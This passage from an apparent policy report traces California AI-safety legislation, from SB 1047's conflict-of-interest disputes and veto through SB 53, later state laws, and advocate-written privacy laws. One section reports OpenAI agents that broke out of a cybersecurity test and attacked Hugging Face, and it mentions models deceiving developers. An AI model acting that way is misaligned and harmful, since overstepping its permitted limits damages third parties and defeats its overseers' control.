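Later events give some support to both sides. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, announced that the company had raised $40 million and had more than 20 customers. Its work appeared in 11 recent system cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Pirate Wires was right that the companies SB 1047 was aimed at would be interested in such tools. But they used them without SB 1047, which supports Gray Swan's claim that its business didn't depend on the bill. The announcement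 is also a sales document that cites tightening regulation around the world as a reason to buy, so regulation evidently helps the company's pitch even if the business doesn't need it.

The claim about power over the industry is harder to sustain. After Wiener narrowed the definition of guidance in April, nothing in the bill gave Gray Swan or CAIS authority to set standards. Gray Swan could still have gained power indirectly. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could compare the developer's protocol with those of similar companies, so if most of them used Shade, a developer that used nothing like it might look careless. But Gray Swan would first have had to persuade most of the industry to buy its product.

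If Gray Swan had tried to sell both tests and audits, it would have had a conflict of its own, because it would have been judging whether its tests were adequate. The California Legislature later took up auditor independence in AB 1405, a bill to bar auditors from auditing companies in which they have a financial interest other than their fee.

### What Hendrycks had to disclose

Gray Swan disclosed its connection to CAIS three days before the Pirate Wires article. But Hendrycks had testified for SB 1047 on 2 July, while the company was still in stealth, so legislators who heard him could not have learned of his role from its public announcements. Gray Swan did not say in its statement whether he had told Wiener, the committee or the other sponsors privately.

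California law does not appear to have required him to tell legislators about his shares. The state's Political Reform Act requires public officials to report their investments and groups that lobby to report their spending. Neither rule requires the president of a sponsoring group, or a witness at a hearing, to disclose shares in a company that a bill might help. The act also forbids registered lobbyists to deceive legislators about material facts, but that rule would be hard to apply to someone who hadn't mentioned his shares, even if he were a registered lobbyist.

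Federal tax rules don't require nonprofits to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy, though the annual return they file asks whether they have a written one. Under a typical policy, an officer reports a financial interest to the organization's board, which may ask him to stay out of related decisions. Such a policy could have covered the president of the Action Fund when the group lobbied for a testing law, but legislators would not necessarily have learned of any interest he reported.

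Many journals hold researchers to a stricter standard by asking them to declare financial interests. It is reasonable to expect the same of a scientist who asks legislators to rely on his expertise. A startup may have good commercial reasons for staying secret, but Hendrycks could have told Wiener in confidence or let a colleague with no stake testify instead. If he told nobody, his failure to disclose is a stronger criticism than the claim that he designed the bill to enrich himself. That claim is weaker because he had been arguing for mandatory safety rules since at least 2023, and the audit mandate came from the committee, not the sponsors' draft.

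### What divestment changed

Once Hendrycks gave up his shares in Gray Swan, a testing company, he would no longer profit from its growth. This mattered because he was president of the Action Fund, which took part in the campaign throughout, and the August amendments, including those on audits, were still to come.

If his shares had influenced his advice or testimony before July, selling them could not undo that. He also remained an unpaid advisor to the company. Someone in that role may still want his colleagues to succeed, and may gain professional standing if they do, though most people would consider that a much weaker interest than owning shares.

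Gray Swan did not say whether Hendrycks would divest by selling his shares, giving them away or returning them to the company, or whether anyone would pay him for them. The statement covered only Hendrycks, whose connection with the bill had caused the controversy, and did not mention any shares held by the second CAIS founder among Gray Swan's leaders.

The $20 million figure that has circulated for what Hendrycks gave up comes from Scott Alexander. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given away about that much equity in an AI company after "trolls" used it to discredit his lobbying. Alexander corrected this in a footnote, writing that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount" and that the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks said he had turned down.

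The $20 million is therefore Hendrycks's own figure for a different company, and the value of his Gray Swan shares is unknown. It also can't be inferred from the $40 million that investors put into Gray Swan in 2026, because that is the amount they invested, not the company's value, and they invested almost two years after he agreed to stop being a shareholder.

Still, Hendrycks gave up his shares and kept campaigning for the bill, when he could have kept the shares and stepped back. This suggests that Gray Swan's profits were not his main reason for supporting SB 1047. It would be stronger evidence if he had given up the shares before the criticism, because by late July keeping them could have damaged both the bill and his reputation.

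### xAI and Scale AI

Hendrycks had advised Musk on AI safety since Musk founded xAI in 2023. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the role paid $1 a year and that he held no equity. If those terms are accurate, he had almost no direct financial interest in xAI's success.

The bill would also have imposed duties on xAI if it trained a covered model. The thresholds and duties were the same for every developer, and a newer company might have found compliance harder than an established one. A critic could still argue that the rules might have slowed xAI's larger rivals, and that Musk, who endorsed SB 1047 in August, had a long-running feud with OpenAI. If Hendrycks helped win Musk's endorsement, as Alexander guessed, he used his influence to help the bill, but that isn't evidence that xAI used him to shape it.

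In November 2024, after the veto, Hendrycks became an advisor to Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. He said the job paid $12 a year and, like his xAI role, came without equity. Because of its timing, the job can't have been an undisclosed interest during the campaign. But he said he and the company had been collaborating on research and model evaluations for the past year, so their work together overlapped with the campaign.

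Goldman describes the Gray Swan criticism as a claim that the bill would require companies to use auditing tools. No version of the bill required this, since developers could choose how to run their tests.

### CAIS's donors

CAIS had an interest in satisfying Open Philanthropy, which had given it about $10 million. Like any advocacy group, it could also attract new donors with a prominent campaign. But the grants are weak evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced the bill's contents, because Pirate Wires, which brought them up, gave no indication that Open Philanthropy had asked for any clause or made its funding conditional on one.

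A different concern involves a donor's own investments. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic might have benefited if SB 1047 had forced rivals to match safety work it was already doing. But Anthropic would also have had to comply, and it asked the legislature to weaken the bill's enforcement. It would have had little reason to do so if it were counting on strict rules to hold back its competitors.

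Gray Swan was a more serious conflict than the xAI job or the Open Philanthropy grants, because Hendrycks personally owned shares in the company and developers might have used its products to comply with SB 1047.

### The opponents' interests

Many opponents had much larger financial interests than a stake in one young testing company. OpenAI, Google and Meta could have faced compliance costs, fines and lawsuits. Andreessen Horowitz profits when the startups it owns shares in gain value, so it had a direct interest in stopping rules it expected to hurt them. Nobody expected the investors to sell their shares before speaking against the bill.

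A legislator who hears from Meta or a venture capital firm knows that it wants to make money, and can discount what it says. CAIS presented itself as a research charity concerned with public safety, so people had less reason to look for a private interest. It is therefore fair to expect fuller disclosure from Hendrycks than from a company lobbyist, but the same expectation should apply to opponents of the bill who spoke as independent experts.

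Fei-Fei Li is the closest comparison. An article that Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten describes her as the founder of a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. According to that article, Li did not mention the connection when she attacked the bill in Fortune, and neither did Nancy Pelosi or the members of Congress who cited her in their statement and letter. Pelosi called her "California's top AI academic," so readers would have assumed she had no financial stake in the bill. Alexander supported the bill and was quoting another critic of its opponents, but if the account is right, all three should have disclosed the connection.

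Li's company, a startup worth $1 billion, would have become a covered developer only by training a model that cost more than $100 million, a tenth of the company's value. It might still have been harmed if larger companies had stopped releasing models it could build on, as Li predicted universities would be. Her financial interest, like Hendrycks's, was therefore indirect. Both had also made arguments that people could check without knowing about their financial interests. Li's claim about a kill switch, for example, was wrong about the amended text.

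Divestment would have been much harder for her. Hendrycks could give up his shares and keep running CAIS, but a founder who sells her whole stake in her main business has more or less left it. She could have disclosed the company and its investors without selling her stake.

Alexander also tried to estimate how much the large companies had at stake by looking at the stock market after the veto. Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, and so did the Nasdaq index. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. Investors would already have priced in about a third of the expected damage, so the veto should have raised share prices by

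33% × total expected damage

If the bill would have cut a company's value by 30%, its shares should have risen about 10 percentage points more than the market. Nothing like that happened. But a 3% loss would have produced a difference of only one point, which is easy to miss among ordinary daily price movements, even though 3% of a trillion-dollar company is $30 billion. The test makes predictions of disaster for the biggest companies look implausible, but it doesn't show that they had little to lose. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz's startups, whose shares weren't publicly traded.

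Alexander also speculated about the AI investments of Pelosi and of Ron Conway, the investor close to Newsom. He himself called the Pelosi theory "conspiratorial" and conceded that Conway had no more AI investments than many other people. Pelosi had no vote on a state bill, and federal law required her to report her stock trades publicly.

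## The veto and which parts of the bill later became law

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. In the fall of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other organizations, he asked for proposals that included some of the duties he had rejected.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to how the bill worked but agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, so he did not accept OpenAI's argument for leaving the subject to the federal government.

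Newsom's main complaint was that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, he wrote, and the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that the final text left out such models. A company that trained a biology model for $20 million would have had no duties, whatever the model could do. But the veto left models of every size as unregulated as before. The problem he described called for a second test aimed at specialized models, like the lower threshold for biology models in Biden's executive order.

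Newsom also wrote that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is half right. The bill's duties fell on the developer of a covered model, so a hospital that used one to sort its email would have had none. But the developer would have had the same duties whether its customers sorted email or ran a power grid. The bill would not have covered a company that ran a power grid with a small model, though rules based on use could have.

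Newsom's third objection was that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He preferred to build on work by the U.S. AI Safety Institute and his own agencies. The objection is fair to the computing threshold, since nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations. It is less fair to the testing requirements, because each developer would have chosen its own tests and considered new guidance as it appeared.

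Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, but he did not mention that the bill's final text let the Government Operations Agency revise the computing thresholds starting in 2027. He also described the Board of Frontier Models as a body that would oversee the development of large models, although by August its main job was to approve the agency's rules.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 casts doubt on some of these reasons. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, applies regardless of how customers use a model, and is harder to update, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Newsom's request for evidence is more credible, since he commissioned a study after the veto and Wiener based SB 53 partly on its findings.

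### Other explanations of the veto

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, didn't believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he pointed out that Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect" only weeks before complaining that the bill covered too few models. Mowshowitz suggested three other motives: worry about the industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's hopes of becoming president.

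Newsom's words support the first. He opened his argument by saying that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

The lobbying was heavy, and some of the opponents' lobbyists had ties to Newsom. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called the governor "in the pocket of lobbyists". Neither writer identifies a meeting, a donation or a witness that would show lobbying changed his decision. This explanation is also hard to separate from the first, because the lobbyists' main message was that the bill would damage innovation.

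Newsom's presidential ambitions are a weak explanation for the veto because they fit opposite positions on regulation. They could account for a veto that pleased technology investors in 2024, and equally well for his demands for stricter rules in 2026, when he was still a likely candidate.

Michael Cohen, another critic in Mowshowitz's collection, argued that if Newsom thought the bill too narrow, he could have told Wiener's office while there was time to change it. This is a good argument against the complaint about small models, but it doesn't rule out that Newsom wanted a different kind of law. Dean Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who took at least some of the veto message at face value.

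Ball and Mowshowitz both feared that Newsom would regulate individual uses of AI, which they thought would burden ordinary businesses. Mowshowitz also thought such rules would do nothing about the most dangerous models, since anyone can use a general-purpose model for harm once it is available. Their fear grew when Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, to help design the state's next steps. But the working group she led with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes reported in June 2025 on transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. The resulting law put duties on developers.

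### SB 53 and its missing sponsor

SB 53 began as a bill about CalCompute and whistleblowers. In July 2025, Wiener added transparency requirements based on the working group's report, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Carnegie Endowment attributed the focus on transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

SB 53 has two tiers. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. Because SB 53 has no cost test, it covers some models that SB 1047 would have missed. At $1 per chip-hour, the earlier estimate put a run of 10^26 operations at about $79 million,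 which is below SB 1047's cost threshold.

The bill became considerably weaker between July and September. The July amendments included yearly outside audits from 2030, and California Assembly staff proposed making developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but neither requirement survived. In their September analysis, Assembly staff listed the cuts made to meet opponents' concerns, including a reduction in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to industry lobbying. One change strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

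SB 53's $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, since it was 10% of a training cost above $100 million. But under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a fine as soon as a large developer fails to follow its published framework. Under SB 1047's final text, a company that skipped a test required by its own plan would have paid no fine until harm occurred or was imminent.

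This is close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. The legislature refused four of the company's requests that year, and SB 53 met all four at least in part. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, doesn't require cloud companies to check their customers, narrows whistleblower protection, and leaves out lawful federal activity and the open-ended category of "other grave harms". The resemblance helps explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53, though it doesn't prove that the company asked for each of these again.

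Other opponents had less to attack in SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that they had moved from warning about liability and prison to complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. They made these complaints mostly in Wiener's office instead of in public. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047, said it would drop its opposition to SB 53 if Wiener amended the bill.

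Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as the third sponsor. The fund's absence is surprising because Nathan Calvin had promised on its behalf, in Senator Scott Wiener's press release after the veto, to keep "advocating fiercely for AI safety in California".

Assembly staff named the three sponsors in both analyses but did not identify the Secure AI Project's founders or explain why the fund had left. The fund was already missing from the sponsors in July, when SB 53 was about to gain audits, so it can't have withdrawn in protest at the September cuts. It may have objected to a transparency bill from the start, or shifted its money and staff to other work, but there is no direct evidence for either.

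### What survived in each law

The table compares SB 1047's final text with the laws that followed. A blank cell means that the provision is absent or unconfirmed.

| SB 1047 | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, for large developers | Yes | Yes | |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours in the June 2025 version | Within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | |
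| Protection for whistleblowers, including contractors | Only employees who work on safety risks | | | |
| A plan for CalCompute, if funded | Yes | | | |
| Yearly outside audit | No | | Yearly report on outside testing | Standards for auditors, but no duty to hire one |
| Ability to shut a model down | No | | | |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | A similar ban in the June 2025 version | | |
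| Customer checks by cloud companies | No | | | |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | No | | | |
| Fines of up to 10% of training cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million | | | |

The biggest omission from SB 53 is liability. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that Wiener ended a social media post about the bill with the words "No liability." Developers can still face lawsuits under other laws. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The suit is consistent with Calvin's 2024 argument that companies were wrong to think nobody could sue them over software, but no court has decided whether the state is right.

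The whistleblower clause also became much narrower. SB 1047 would have protected an engineer or a contractor who reported any dangerous AI model. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the same danger would have to rely on older laws. The San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that Wiener could not recall key details when asked that November about the late changes.

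### New York, Illinois and the auditing laws

The California Governor's Office (2026) claimed that other states had modeled their laws on SB 53. This is true of the final version of New York's RAISE Act, but not of the version the legislature passed in June 2025, before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. The June version would also have barred some dangerous releases, which made it closer to SB 1047. According to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53. She signed it on 19 December.

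Illinois lawmakers went further on outside checks. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, published before SB 315 became law, said the bill would require the largest companies to publish yearly summaries of independent testing. This is the closest any of the three states has come to SB 1047's audits. Illinois also chose SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline over SB 53's 15 days, though regulators commonly use 72 hours for data breaches too.

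California took up AI audits again in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Bauer-Kahan's committee had made SB 1047's audits mandatory in June 2024. She told CBS News, in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, that the industry should not "grade its own homework". The Future of Life Institute had made the same complaint about SB 1047's first version.

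The CBS headline overstates the laws. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that companies do not have to use the auditors. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required audits from 2026 but would not have had rules for auditors until 2027. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*, so outside groups were still proposing AI laws in California without CAIS.

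### The shutdown proposal returns

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Newsom cited the attack when he issued an executive order on 18 September. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) printed his office's announcement, which listed four ideas for experts to consider:

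- independent verifiers working inside AI companies' offices
- outside verification of the safety documents companies already file
- a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, which outsiders would keep testing
- a wider definition of the incidents companies must report

The order did not impose any of these duties on companies. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, it called for recommendations by 16 November and set deadlines for the new auditing laws: 1 May 2027 for the application rules for verifiers and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the auditor registry.

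The reporting proposal addressed a gap that the legislature had helped create. SB 53 requires a report when loss of control over a model causes death or injury. The July 2025 version of the bill also counted property damage, which might have covered an attack on another company's systems. The final law covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt, but an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not necessarily involve deceiving the developer.

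Newsom released the experts' recommendations on 18 November. The experts were Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, and three academics, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They proposed mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Companies would have to show that they could shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to act.

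Several proposals restored parts of SB 1047 or went beyond them. The panel wanted to protect contractors who report dangers, as SB 1047 would have done. It proposed a 48-hour reporting deadline, compared with 72 hours in SB 1047. The proposed licensing of auditors resembled the state accreditation that appeared in SB 1047's June 2024 version and that the legislature removed two weeks later. The panel also suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of the testing group METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that choose them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

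Other ideas had no counterpart in SB 1047. The state could limit companies' use of AI to design more capable AI, often called recursive self-improvement, and companies would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI development. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, which both of Wiener's bills had included only as a plan.

Senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish the amounts and have them independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. SB 1047 had no spending rule and would have judged a company by its precautions. A fixed percentage is easier to check than reasonable care, but a company could meet it with research that did little to make its own models safer.

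None of the panel's recommendations had become law by 18 November. Legislators were due back on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Wiener had just won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress and planned to introduce a federal AI safety bill.

### How much came from SB 1047

SB 1047 deserves much of the credit for SB 53. Assembly staff wrote that SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act, and the working group's report. Newsom had set up that group because of his veto. The 2026 incidents can't explain SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both became law in 2025.

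The auditing laws are a less certain case. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan announced in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, that they were amending their two bills to work together. The attack may still have helped persuade Newsom to sign them, and he cited it when he ordered agencies to put the laws into effect faster.

The incidents did more than SB 1047 to bring about the September order and the November recommendations. Newsom had rejected a mandatory shutdown capability in 2024 and signed a law without one in 2025, and he asked for one only after the attacks. SB 1047 had made the idea familiar in Sacramento, and Wiener said he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026". But Microsoft had proposed "safety brakes" before SB 1047 existed, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework already included outside audits, so officials looking for a response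 to runaway agents would probably have considered both without Wiener's bill.

CAIS's contribution is harder to find in the later laws than Wiener's. The clause closest to its research, which asked developers to rule out dangerous capabilities before training, was gone from SB 1047 by June 2024. SB 53 did not restore it, and it was not among the main proposals Newsom announced in November 2026.

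## Other California technology laws written by advocates

Outside groups had written California technology laws before SB 1047. A San Francisco property developer paid for the campaign that led to the state's main privacy law, passed in 2018. A British children's charity sponsored a 2022 law on how websites treat young users, and civil liberties groups sponsored a 2015 law on police access to emails and phones. Governors signed all three, though courts later blocked much of the 2022 law.

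### The California Consumer Privacy Act

Alastair Mactaggart made his money in real estate. He developed a privacy measure with two friends, Rick Arney, who worked in finance, and Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer who had worked on intelligence matters in Washington. None of the three was a technologist. *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* (2018), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes them as "three obscure civilians", with Mactaggart as financier.

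They did not need a legislator, because Californians who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to the voters. In 2018 a proposal needed 365,880 valid signatures, and the campaign submitted about 629,000. Mactaggart reportedly spent more than $3 million gathering them (Fox and Hounds Daily, *Major Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law After Whirlwind Week*, 2018), or almost $5 each. The California Secretary of State (2018) declared the measure eligible for the ballot on 25 June after checking a random sample of the signatures.

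According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, the initiative would have let people stop certain businesses from selling or disclosing their personal information. Technology and telecommunications companies were preparing to fight it, but Facebook had stopped funding the opposition in April, after news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users.

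Legislators also had reason to worry about Mactaggart's measure, because a drafting mistake in it could have lasted for years. They cannot change a law that voters have passed unless the voters agree or the law itself allows it, and this measure allowed changes only with the support of 70% of each house.

A 2014 reform made a deal possible by letting proponents withdraw an initiative until the state certified it for the ballot. In 2018 the deadline was 28 June. Lawmakers introduced an alternative on 21 June, according to the law firm Hunton (2018). JD Supra's *California Legislative Effort to Avert Privacy Ballot Initiative* (2018) recounts that they put it into AB 375, a privacy bill that had already died. Assemblymember Ed Chau carried the bill, and Senator Bob Hertzberg helped negotiate the deal. Mactaggart promised to withdraw the initiative if the bill became law by the deadline.

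The timetable left almost no time for lobbying over the wording. A bill's text must be public for 72 hours before the legislature can vote on it, as the law firm Manatt explained in *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative Takes Major Step* (2018). Lawmakers last amended AB 375 on 25 June, and any later change would have pushed the vote past the deadline, so they had to accept the text or face the initiative. The bill passed 69–0 in the Assembly and 36–0 in the Senate, Capitol Weekly (2018) reported, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day.

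The biggest thing business gained was protection from lawsuits. Suppose a company with a million Californian customers ignored their requests not to sell their data. The initiative would have let each customer sue for at least $1,000, so the company could have owed

1,000,000 × $1,000 = $1 billion

Under AB 375, only the Attorney General could sue the company for this. Customers could sue over some data breaches, for up to $750 per customer. A breach affecting all one million customers could still cost the company $750 million, but a company that kept its data secure faced much less risk.

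Businesses also benefited because the legislature could amend AB 375 by simple majority. Consumers gained the right to ask a company to delete their information, which the initiative had not included. Mactaggart told the Sacramento Bee that the bill was less far-reaching than his initiative but more than good enough. Manatt, which advises businesses, called it "a better, more workable option" in *California Governor Signs Sweeping New Privacy Legislation* (2018).

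Companies could use the same tactic. The Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018) reported that paint manufacturers "blinked" in the same week. They withdrew their own initiative after legislators agreed to shelve three bills they had introduced only to punish the industry for filing it.

### Amendments and Proposition 24

The legislature published its first amendments to the privacy act within about two months, and everyone involved had expected more, according to IAPP. It passed several amendments in 2019, including a temporary exemption for most of the data companies hold on their employees. Business groups wanted broader changes before the law took effect in January 2020.

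Mactaggart then proposed another ballot initiative, Proposition 24, which about 56% of voters approved in November 2020. It expanded the privacy act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. The legislature can amend the law by majority vote, but only in ways that further its purpose. The advocates no longer agreed on what a strong privacy law should contain, and both Ross, Mactaggart's partner in 2018, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in California opposed the initiative.

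The law is now stronger than the version Brown signed. Mactaggart could risk accepting a weaker bill in 2018 partly because he could pay for another campaign if the legislature weakened it further.

### The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act

The sponsors of the 2022 law, AB 2273, began with Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which was already in force. The code sets 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, was its architect, and the British data protection regulator wrote it. Kidron's charity, the 5Rights Foundation, then promoted a version in California.

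A staff analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *AB 2273* (2022), names 5Rights and Common Sense, a group that rates media for families, as the bill's source. The 5Rights Foundation mentioned only itself in its announcement, *California passes landmark child data protection law setting global trend*.

Their expertise was in children's rights and in getting the British code adopted. The charity claimed in *California Age Appropriate Design Code* that the British rules had already influenced changes to YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. If so, the companies could hardly say that compliance was impossible. The California version differed from the British code, which Tech Policy Press' *The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* describes as more specific about what companies should do.

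It is unclear how much the sponsors spent. A public relations firm, Bryson Gillette, ran a media campaign for a coalition led by 5Rights, according to WARC's *California Kids Code & California Age Appropriate Design Bill Summary*. The campaign followed the late 2021 leak of Instagram's own research, in which one in three teenage girls said the app made their body image issues worse. The sponsors had no ballot initiative to use as leverage, but they could cite this research as evidence of harm.

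The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed AB 2273, as they later opposed SB 1047. In April 2022 the bill gave rule-making power to the new privacy agency, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2273 (Wicks)* (2022). The final law gave that power to the Attorney General, set up an advisory working group, moved the start date from January to July 2024, and gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before facing penalties. These changes suited business, but the record does not show which of them the opponents requested.

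The Assembly passed the bill 72–0 in May. Its author, Buffy Wicks, chaired the committee that made the August amendments to SB 1047 two years later. Scott Wiener voted for Wicks's bill in committee. Newsom's office celebrated the law in *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children's Online Data and Privacy* (2022).

### The Design Code in court

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued in December 2022. In September 2023, federal judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the entire law before it could take effect.

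The data protection impact assessment requirement fared worst in court. Before launching a service that children were likely to use, a company had to report on how its design might harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that this probably violated the First Amendment, because the state was in effect using companies as censors by asking them to judge which lawful content was harmful and keep it from children.

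Britain has no First Amendment, so British regulators' experience with the code could not have prepared 5Rights for this problem. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed the ruling but noted that ordinary privacy protections often don't raise this problem.

The appeals court sent most of the other questions back to Freeman because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole before anyone has applied it to a particular company. The challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which means working out what the law would require of many different businesses. Freeman blocked the whole law again in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

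In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed much of that decision. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that NetChoice had not produced the evidence needed to strike down the whole law or its requirement that companies estimate users' ages. But the court continued to block four restrictions on using children's data and a ban on "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate people into choices such as giving up personal information. It found these provisions too vague for a company to know what they prohibited.

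Both sides claimed victory. NetChoice said five of the six provisions it had challenged remained blocked. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the decision a "critical win" (CNA, *US appeals court voids much of injunction*, 2026). NetChoice's count leaves out the duties it had not challenged separately. Several of these took effect on 3 April, including high-privacy default settings and limits on tracking a child's location (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*, 2026).

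Wicks then wrote a replacement, AB 2246, sponsored by the advocacy group Children Now. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), the bill drops the impact assessments and narrows the vague ban on using data in ways "materially detrimental" to a child. The new ban covers uses that a company knows, or has reason to know, will cause an average child significant mental suffering or discrimination. The bill also doubles the maximum penalties, to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

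The replacement passed 71–1 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2246* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *Age Appropriate Design Code Act* reports that Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 and that it replaces the 2022 law on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps much of the sponsors' original design but drops the risk assessments.

SB 1047's risk assessments concerned weapons and cyberattacks, so the state would have had a stronger defense against a free-speech challenge than it had for assessments of harmful content. No court ruled on the question because the bill was vetoed.

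### The Electronic Communications Privacy Act

The 2015 law, SB 178, generally requires police in California to get a warrant before they obtain someone's emails, location records or other electronic data from a company, or search a phone. It has exceptions, including for emergencies, and courts can suppress evidence that police obtained in violation of it.

Its official sponsors were the ACLU's California affiliates, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the California Newspaper Publishers Association. Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter supported the bill. Lawyers from the civil liberties groups worked on the text with Senator Mark Leno, a San Francisco Democrat who had been writing bills on the subject for years. The lawyers knew the law well from suing over government searches, and their groups could rely on permanent legal staff instead of paying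 for a ballot campaign.

The technology companies had good reason to help. Police were asking them for customers' data under a 1986 federal law, and a clear warrant rule would let the companies refuse weak requests without seeming to obstruct an investigation. Most of the bill's burden fell on police and prosecutors, whose associations led the opposition.

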